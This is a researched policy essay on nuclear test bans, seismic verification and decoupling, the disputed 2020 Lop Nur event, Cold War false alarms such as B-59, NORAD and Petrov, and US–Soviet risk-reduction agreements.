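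Even small nuclear explosions are useful for weapons work. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences. According to the report, explosions below 100 tons of TNT equivalent could help with safety and with simple, unboosted fission weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help designers validate some new implosion designs and prove compact weapons. How much a ban limits weapons work therefore depends on how small an explosion other countries can detect.

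### Three bans and the pace of testing

Public alarm over radioactive fallout led to the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also discussed banning underground tests, but could not agree on how many inspections of suspicious tremors to allow. France and China refused to sign, and France went on testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980.

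The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) recounts that negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the limit blank in the printed text until Nixon and Brezhnev settled it in Moscow.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises agree that this rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. The test-ban treaty permits "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. It takes effect only when all 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The US Senate rejected it by 51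 votes to 48 in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The table shows rounded yearly averages calculated from published lists such as SIPRI's *Nuclear Explosions 1945–1998*. It counts joint American-British tests as British and explosions set off together as one test.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–62, before the first treaty | 27 | 22 | 51 |
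| 1964–73, after tests moved underground | 39 | 17 | 63 |
| 1975–84, after the 150-kiloton limit | 18 | 24 | 54 |
| 1987–96, before the comprehensive ban | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 1997–2026, after it | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The 1963 treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet open-air tests, which greatly benefited health, but it did not slow testing, and American designers tested more often than before. The 1974 treaty limited the size of explosions rather than their number, and each side carried out roughly 300 more tests before the treaty entered into force in 1990. The American testing rate had already fallen by 1971, so the 1974 treaty does not explain that decline. Designers also kept producing new warheads, partly by testing them at reduced yield.

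Testing almost ended after 1996, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before negotiations on the treaty opened in 1994. China and France are better evidence that the treaty mattered. Both announced during the talks that they needed a few more tests (Hall 2026, *30 years later*), and both stopped in 1996. If they had planned to stop anyway, they would have had less reason to hurry. China gave up the most because it had so few tests to build on.

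Outside the treaty, India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea six times from 2006 to 2017.

### How seismologists recognise an explosion

Seismologists tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves that squeeze and stretch the ground along their path. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists also check depth, because most earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill.

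The ground's constant background trembling can hide weak signals. To detect them, seismologists can combine recordings from an array, a group of sensors spread over several kilometres. This partly cancels the background noise, and sensitivity improves with the square root of the number of sensors, so sixteen can improve it up to fourfold. Seismologists can also search for tremors with the same wave pattern as a known event nearby. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, puts the gain from this matching at about tenfold.

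The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of seismic stations, underwater microphones, radioactivity samplers and detectors of low-frequency sound. It had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities by February 2026. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Near former test sites, where new signals can be compared with old recordings, the threshold may fall to a few tons or less, according to a 2020 report that Liang cites.

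### What the 1988 experiment settled

Checking the 150-kiloton limit was harder than detecting a test, because seismologists had to estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its tremor, which also depends on the rock the waves pass through. Waves from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan lose less energy on the way to distant stations than waves from Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same yield.

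The resulting error could be large. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and Soviet geology adds 0.3. An analyst using the Nevada scale would then overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 380 kilotons. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed this mistake for false claims of Soviet cheating, which the Reagan administration had used as a reason not to ratify the treaty.

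Private citizens helped break the deadlock. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations at both countries' test sites. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, this made it hard for the Reagan administration to stay uninvolved, and the two governments agreed to measure each other's tests.

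In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a device of 100 to 150 kilotons while the other's scientists watched, in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in September. As the shock wave spread, it crushed a cable lowered into the ground near the device, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield without any need to correct for distant geology. American seismologists could then check their Nevada scale against a Soviet explosion of known size, which confirmed that the scale had exaggerated Soviet yields.

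One calibrated explosion could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. But the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had almost identical yields close to 150 kilotons, which is consistent with a government keeping to a limit. The OTA, a research office of the US Congress, had already judged in May 1988 that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. The two governments agreed on new checking procedures, and the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) adds that the long negotiations changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and set precedents for tighter limits.

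Outsiders counted small tests less accurately. Russian officials later listed 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, of which earlier published lists had included only 279.

### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

When a nuclear device explodes in close contact with rock, the shock crushes and melts the rock around it and sends a strong wave outward. If the device hangs in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas spreads before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently. The rock springs back instead of breaking, and much less energy turns into seismic waves, an effect called decoupling.

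The largest recorded reduction in an explosion's seismic signal was in a salt cavity, where the explosion looked 70 times smaller than it was. The National Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, so a 400-ton explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Kitov reports that the Soviet Union hid one test, in a salt cavity at Azgir in Kazakhstan, from seismic stations abroad.

Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Diggers would have to remove some 33,000 cubic metres of rock, about 90,000 tonnes, without satellites noticing. In principle, muffling the seismic signal by a factor of 20 could bring a 10-kiloton test down to the network's 500-ton threshold, but that would require ten times as much digging. Radioactive gas could also leak through cracks and give the test away. Salt seals better than granite, but China held its tests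 at Lop Nur in granite and other hard rock. If stations can detect five tons there, a test in hard rock could stay hidden only up to about 100 to 200 tons.

### The dispute over Lop Nur

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said four days later that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions", as Losey (2025) reports in *Experts*.

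The US government explained the phrase on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that it referred to Russian and Chinese explosions in breach of their moratoria. DiNanno said China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide its activities, and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

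The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded that day by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, disagreed in an interview for Brumfiel (2026), *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The ratio of seismic waves fits an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it could have been natural. If it was an explosion in contact with rock, it would have yielded perhaps tens of tons. The CTBTO (2026) found two very small events twelve seconds apart and said its data could not establish their cause.

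SWP takes the accusation more seriously. It interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing after the blast, and estimates a hidden yield of 200 to 400 tons, too much for a permitted experiment. But the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit one collapsing cavity, although position estimates for such faint tremors are rough. The yield estimate also assumes decoupling. Without a cavity, the signal fits a yield of about 10 tons, which a chemical explosion could produce.

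Faint tremors are also common in the region. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June and found thirty weak events across a wide area around Lop Nur, twelve of them on 22 June. Most came during working hours and near sites of known activity, which suggests mining. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on 22 June, though a country conducting a secret test would have concealed the signs.

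China had a motive to test, and in recent years it has dug at least one new tunnel and expanded the site. A small nuclear test is therefore plausible, but the published data do not show that one took place. Yeaw declined to say whether the government had other intelligence.

On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel in Nevada to learn what a decoupled test looks like. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, says they added radioactive tracers and recorded the blast with seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers. The explosion did not start a nuclear chain reaction, so the comprehensive ban permits it. But other governments have only American assurances that no chain reaction occurred, and Washington would be suspicious of similar work at Lop Nur.

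*Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) proposes a way to remove the doubt. A fission explosion releases an intense burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock unhindered, so a cavity cannot muffle them. Detectors near a chemical blast could show that no fission explosion had occurred while revealing little else, but the host country would have to allow them on site. China and Russia declined a Biden administration invitation to observe work in Nevada. The Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China in October 2026, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The treaty's short-notice inspections become available only once it enters into force.

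No state had openly resumed explosive nuclear testing by 9 October 2026, when Daryl Kimball gave the remarks in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The last test that any government had declared was North Korea's in September 2017.

### Does less testing make nuclear use less likely?

Supporters of a test ban argue that it slows the development of new warheads, discourages more states from acquiring nuclear weapons and calms rivalry. Campaign groups make these arguments in a joint statement, the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

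Test bans have partly restricted warhead design. Since 1992 the United States has deployed only warheads derived from designs it had already tested. It has still adapted those designs for new uses, including a low-yield version of a submarine warhead that it deployed around 2020. China has built up its arsenal without any acknowledged test, so the ban does not limit numbers. It may do more to restrict small weapons meant for a regional war. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Brumfiel that China might want tests to develop low-yield weapons for a limited war with the United States. But tests have also helped to make weapons safer. If Chinese designers lack data on how warheads behave in a fire or crash, the ban could leave a somewhat higher risk of accident.

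Test bans have a weaker direct effect on new nuclear states, because a state can build a first bomb without testing it, and North Korea tested despite sanctions. The ban probably helps more by supporting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely on the understanding that negotiators would finish a test ban by 1996. If nuclear states resumed testing, other members would have one more reason to doubt the treaty's bargain.

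History supports the claim that one country's tests prompt another's. The United States and the Soviet Union informally paused testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The United States followed within two weeks, and in 1962 the two countries carried out about 175 tests. Pakistan tested in May 1998, seventeen days after India. At the end of August 2026 the UN warned that any new test could set off another arms race, according to Associated Press' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

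When one country stops testing, others do not always follow. The Soviet Union stopped testing for eighteen months in the mid-1980s, but the Reagan administration rejected a full ban and kept testing, as von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) describe in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*.

Every step in the argument from rivalry to nuclear use is uncertain, and nobody has measured how much a round of tests adds to the chance of war. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil a year after their tests, but they had also fought over Kashmir before either had nuclear weapons. The ban has probably lowered the risk of nuclear use somewhat, mostly by removing one cause of alarm between rivals and by slowing weapons development in newer nuclear powers.

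### Would untested weapons still work?

Critics argue that the ban could weaken deterrence. Plutonium cores age, factories replace parts, and the computer models used in place of tests rely largely on Cold War data. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that testing makes nuclear conflict less likely because a country that tests knows its weapons work.

A few tests would not establish that, however. Designers would need 59 successful tests in a row to be 95 percent confident that a type of warhead failed no more than one time in twenty. In the early 1980s the United States carried out about 18 tests a year across all its types. Scattered failures would not undermine deterrence, since 1,500 warheads that each had a one in five chance of failing would still produce about 1,200 explosions. A fault shared by every warhead of one type would be far more serious, and a single test could reveal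 it. Keeping several types in service guards against such a fault.

American laboratories reply that they understand the weapons better now than when they tested them with nuclear explosions. They have carried out 34 subcritical experiments since 1992, each releasing about as much fission energy as a tenth of a milligram of TNT. They also use X-ray machines to photograph imploding mock-ups, lasers to study fusion, and some of the world's fastest computers. The programme costs $10 billion to $16 billion a year. SWP argues that these methods show why a weapon works, whereas explosive tests mainly showed that it did. It also argues that no current problem urgently requires an explosive test. Poorer nuclear powers cannot easily afford such a programme.

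Doubts about reliability may also weaken the case for striking first more than the case for retaliating. In the earlier example of an attack on 1,000 silos, two warheads per silo, each with a 0.7 chance of success, left about 90 intact. If the attacker could count on only a 0.5 chance, about 250 would survive. A retaliating country needs far less certainty, because an attacker must fear even a partly reliable reply. Doubts could still push a government to build more warheads as insurance, offsetting some of this benefit.

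The heads of the American weapons laboratories and the commander of nuclear forces assess the stockpile every year. If they found it inadequate, SWP says, the United States would resume testing. It could carry out a simple test within six to ten months and a fully instrumented one within two to three years, while tests for a new weapon could take up to five years. American law also allows testing to resume if another country tests, so the accusation against China could become the legal basis for an American test. Experts largely agree that China would gain most from a general return to testing. China has conducted only 45 tests, so its designers would learn more from each new one than American designers would.

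## Near misses and the measures meant to prevent them

Several times since 1945, Soviet and American officers have wrongly believed, or come close to believing, that war had begun, and each time nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Doubts about whether a warhead would work matter little to an officer who thinks the war has started. Limits on weapons and tests do little to prevent such mistakes, so governments have also agreed on risk-reduction measures such as the hotline.

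### Sorting the incidents

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and built a model with 14 scenarios in two main groups. In one group, a government intends to strike first, typically after a crisis or a conventional war has escalated. In the other, it strikes first because it wrongly believes it is retaliating. A computer fault, human error, military exercise or harmless rocket could mislead it, as could a nuclear explosion caused by an accident or by terrorists.

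In the model, a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons rises with tension and with alarms, and the state uses them if the inclination crosses a threshold. A strong norm against nuclear use raises the threshold, and having low-yield weapons may lower it. The same false alarm could therefore be harmless in a quiet year but lead to nuclear use in a crisis. Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, which experts disagree about. They cite Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who think many incidents came quite close, and Bruno Tertrais, who thinks none has come close since 1945.

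### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Americans who later hunted them did not know about the torpedoes. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, sailed on the submarine B-59. In a 1997 talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov described compartments at 50°C or hotter, sailors fainting, and days of explosions from grenades the Americans dropped as a signal to surface. On 24 October Washington had issued a notice explaining its signals. But the submarines had unreliable contact with Moscow and relied on snatches of American radio for news, so the crews may never have received the notice.

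B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired cannon past the hull. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had started. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get below at once because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order to prepare the torpedo never reached the torpedo officer.

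This version comes from men who did not witness the exchange, including the commander of another submarine, whom the Archive interviewed fifty years later. Arkhipov, the only eyewitness to describe it publicly, said nothing about a nuclear order or his own part. He was angry that a newspaper had published the story and may have wanted to protect the navy's reputation. According to other accounts cited by Baum and colleagues, Savitsky was never close to firing.

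Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggests that if the reports are correct, a 25 percent chance of the crew using the torpedo would not be unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. That estimate treats the decision as a vote between the two officers and largely leaves out the later steps, in which the crew would have had to carry out the order and Washington would have had to respond with nuclear weapons.

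Fear of retaliation cannot have restrained a captain who thought the war had already begun. A colleague's judgement and a blocked stairway seem to have done more to stop him. Fear probably did restrain Kennedy, who at first favoured air strikes and an invasion but chose a blockade after a week of secret discussion. American officials learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. McNamara later said the invaders would almost surely have been attacked with nuclear weapons.

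Keeping nuclear torpedoes off submarines would have made the Soviet submarine B-59 safer, but a cap on strategic warheads would not have. The United States and the Soviet Union did not pledge to stop carrying those torpedoes on board until 1991.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system used two kinds of sensor, whose readings could be checked against each other. Satellites detected the heat of a launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers at four command posts held a conference call. If they could not rule out a threat, senior commanders joined a second call. The president would join only if there was a third call.

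In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater counted 147 calls about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about one every four days. Four led to the second of three levels of call, and none to the third. One of the four, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The White House military aide William Odom was on the call and, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

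On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a mass attack because test software simulating a Soviet strike had entered the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Engineers could not reproduce the failure.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the checks in a memorandum to Carter attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Other command posts received some sensor data directly, and within a minute their officers noticed that the satellites and radars showed nothing. Brown wrote that officials ruled the attack false in under six minutes and that "the systems worked as designed". But according to a heading in a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. If the heading is right,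 Brown made the response sound more orderly than it was.

Brown also told Carter that new rules had made another such incident impossible. On 3 June 1980 a screen at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own sensors showed nothing, and command posts were receiving conflicting numbers, which helped persuade officers that the data were false.

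Investigators blamed a faulty chip that, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD repeated the error on 6 June while trying to find its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the messages and added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending.

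In one of these alarms, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to say that 250 Soviet missiles were in the air, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The president would have had three to seven minutes to decide. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, tells the story in his memoirs. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980.

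Procedures and people willing to doubt their screens kept these alarms from escalating. A smaller arsenal would not have prevented the alarms, but one less dependent on vulnerable silos would have given the president less reason to decide within minutes.

### Soviet and Russian alarms in 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

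The warning came at a bad time, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. If Petrov had passed it on, his superiors could also have noticed that the radars showed nothing, so he may not have been the last safeguard. Nobody can know what they would have decided in the time they had.

That November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that Soviet officials misread it as possible preparation for a real strike and raised the readiness of their own forces. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that Washington may have put relations "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). But the historian Simon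 Miles, drawing on Soviet-bloc records, regards much of the war scare as a myth. The known Soviet readiness measures could reflect either ordinary caution or real fear.

In January 1995 Russian radars detected a large research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway. The scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the officers who ran the warning system. President Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert and consulted his commanders for several minutes.

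Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the closest calls on record. The danger may also have been small, since relations were good and there was only one rocket, which was heading away from Russia. But Russian officers had reason to worry about a single missile, because an explosion high above their radars could have blinded them before a larger attack. Having time to watch the rocket's path probably mattered most. Having more or fewer weapons would have made little difference, and an agreement to give notice helps only if the notice reaches the right people.

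### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The danger in the most recent serious crisis between nuclear states was escalation rather than a false alarm. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May Indian forces struck what India called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Both countries then attacked military sites with missiles and drones. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Reports spread that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence minister denied that one was planned. Senior officers from the two armies agreed a ceasefire by telephone the same day.

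President Trump said American mediation had prevented a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Indian officials said that the two armies had settled the matter directly and that Pakistan had made no nuclear threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists the episode among the occasions when the United States helped the two countries reduce risk.

Both governments could expect terrible retaliation, which probably helped keep the fighting short but did not prevent four days of strikes deep inside a nuclear state. This fits the stability-instability paradox. The strike in Rawalpindi was particularly dangerous because Pakistani commanders could not be sure whether India was aiming at a runway or at their ability to control their nuclear forces. Fewer warheads on either side would not have removed that doubt.

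India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and, in a separate agreement, to give notice of ballistic missile tests. The notice agreement does not cover cruise missiles, although India relies on them heavily. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. Extending the agreement to cruise missiles and accidental launches would be a modest improvement.

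### Safeguards, organisations and luck

The American political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that organisations cannot make nuclear weapons as safe as they believe. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which is that small faults in a system with many quickly interacting parts will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Safeguards can make the problem worse, because each one adds parts that can fail. The alarm of June 1980, for example, came from messages meant to check that the lines were working.

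Sagan also argued that organisations learn badly from their mistakes. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he criticised officials for blaming the alarms on a chip or a person who had loaded the wrong tape, rather than on deeper flaws in the command system. The record partly supports him. Brown's assurance in November 1979 covered only the fault that had just occurred, and in June 1980 he warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alarm. In 1985 the GAO testified, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that NORAD had addressed the earlier faults but that false events had not stopped.

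The alarms might have ended differently if they had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater recorded four serious alarms in eighteen months. At that rate, a thirteen-day crisis like that of 1962 would have about a 9 percent chance of overlapping with one. The true chance could be higher, because forces on alert move more and give the other side more signals to misread. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for take-off and respond in kind. An American official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

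The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that in some crises the outcome did not depend on the measures meant to control it, and that a good outcome was then luck. In his view, officials and scholars who know that a crisis ended well tend to look for the good decisions that ended it, and so become too confident that leaders can manage the next one. Such explanations leave out details like the blocked stairway on B-59. Anyone can call a good outcome lucky afterwards, so the argument is most convincing when the record shows that a decision-maker was badly wrong about the facts, as Savitsky apparently was about the Americans' intentions and Washington was about the weapons in Cuba.

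Defenders of the system answer that people caught every one of these errors. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machines, and said the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* accepts that so many harmless alarms show that the checks are fairly good, but not foolproof.

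The number of alarms that ended without a launch is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose there were 100 alarms a year for 40 years and none led to a launch. By the rule of three, the chance of a launch per alarm is then probably below 3 in 4,000. At 100 alarms a year, that still allows a yearly chance of up to 7.5 percent, the same limit the rule gives for 40 years without a launch when alarms aren't counted.

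How far each alarm went is more informative. About 3 percent of the 147 possible threats reached the second kind of conference call. If the same share of those had reached the third, a false alarm would have reached the president about once in 14 years, and the president might still have waited. Nobody has shown that the two shares are equal, but the example shows why officers' stopping alarms early is better evidence for the system than the absence of war.

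Hellman uses near misses to estimate the risk of nuclear deterrence failing, which he puts at around 1 percent a year. He compares each year to a coin toss in which we learn more from a coin that teeters on its edge than from one that lands flat. The supersonic airliner Concorde had never killed a passenger before its crash in 2000, but its tyres had failed far more often than those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Analysts could have seen the danger by studying these early steps towards an accident.

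A rough check gives a similar figure. Kennedy later put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. One such crisis in the 66 years Hellman counts would mean a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent. But Kennedy was guessing, and the war he meant might not have become nuclear. Someone who agrees with Tertrais could start from much lower odds and get a much lower yearly risk.

The evidence suggests that checks on false alarms have worked well in calm periods, when officers had reason to doubt that an enemy would attack. They have rarely been tested in a severe crisis, and the B-59 episode, if the accounts are right, is a bad sign. The Soviet Union also came to rely less on people. During the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders to the missile force under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact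 with leaders.

### Agreements that limit no weapons

The Cuban crisis led directly to the hotline, and other agreements between Washington and Moscow followed.

| Agreement | What it provides | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct written link between the capitals | Operating |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of an accidental or unexplained nuclear incident | In force |
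| Incidents-at-sea agreement, 1972 | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea | In force |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | A line staffed around the clock for treaty notices and other messages | Operating, with far fewer notices to carry |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Working |

The hotline, which has never been a red telephone, consisted of teletype circuits in 1977. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) estimated that a short message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming message took about ten minutes, longer than the warning time for some submarine-launched missiles. Negotiators had therefore agreed in 1976 on six short codes for use with the accidents agreement. For example, "ATOM 222" meant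 that warning systems had detected unidentified objects and the sender wanted an urgent explanation.

The codes seem well suited to the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but there is no sign that anyone used them. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, once the press had reported it, Brezhnev complained to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". A State Department adviser thought Washington's reply was insulting. The channel worked, but it did not make either government more forthcoming. There is limited public evidence that the hotline has helped. The Pentagon paper cited only its use during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, because presidents had chosen not to disclose other occasions.

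The incidents-at-sea agreement is the measure that most directly addresses what happened to B-59. It forbids crews to aim weapons at passing ships in mock attacks or shine searchlights on their bridges, and it forbids pilots to simulate attacks on ships. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged it a quiet success in 1985, and the two navies kept meeting under it even when other contacts had stopped. The agreement cannot restrain a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed.

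The risk reduction centres began work in 1988. American senators had wanted them to help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine, but Soviet negotiators preferred a narrower role. Staff still test the line every two hours. On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the Pentagon cut its link to the Russian military, the State Department used the centre to tell Moscow that American forces were going on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia".

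Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this message with the Norwegian notice of 1995, and think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right officers if it had gone through the Russian centre. They acknowledge that there is little public evidence of what the centres have prevented. In 2001 Putin was also the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush, so Moscow might have understood the alert without the message. The comparison illustrates well how a centre could help, but two cases are too few to show how often it does.

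Launch notices have the clearest mechanism for preventing false alarms. On 14 March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands set off one of the four serious American alarms. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference call ended five minutes later, when officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. Advance notice would have told them to expect the launches, but it would not have prevented the other three alarms, two of which came from computer systems and one from a falling rocket body.

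All of these measures have outlasted the treaties that capped strategic weapons. In March 2026 a reporter asked Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, about an American missile test, and he said the launch agreement was working, according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). On the day New START expired, American and Russian commanders agreed to resume high-level contacts after a break of more than four years, as the Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications* reported. But New START had supplied much of the risk reduction centres' routine work, including 2,073 messages in 2022. Regular messages keep staff practised and give both sides confidence that a message is genuine, and far fewer are now sent.

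The largest gap in these measures involves China, which has a launch notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States. China reportedly gave the United States little warning before it tested a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026. The United States has proposed launch notices and crisis communications among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the five have not agreed. In 2024 the United States and China stated that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether either has since acted on this.

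## Experiments, war games and expert forecasts

People who could have used nuclear weapons in past crises had several reasons not to, and the records rarely show which one mattered most. Researchers can separate these reasons by asking people what they would do in an invented scenario, such as one in which the enemy cannot retaliate. They can also ask specialists how likely nuclear war is and what would make it less likely. The answers are evidence of people's judgements, which may differ from what a government would do.

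### Is there a taboo apart from deterrence?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The United States did not use them against North Vietnam or, in 1991, Iraq, though neither could have responded with nuclear weapons. She attributes this restraint partly to a taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong even when it would bring a military advantage. The taboo can also restrain leaders who don't hold this belief but expect others to condemn them. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would have to be destroyed, so they evidently saw it as an obstacle.

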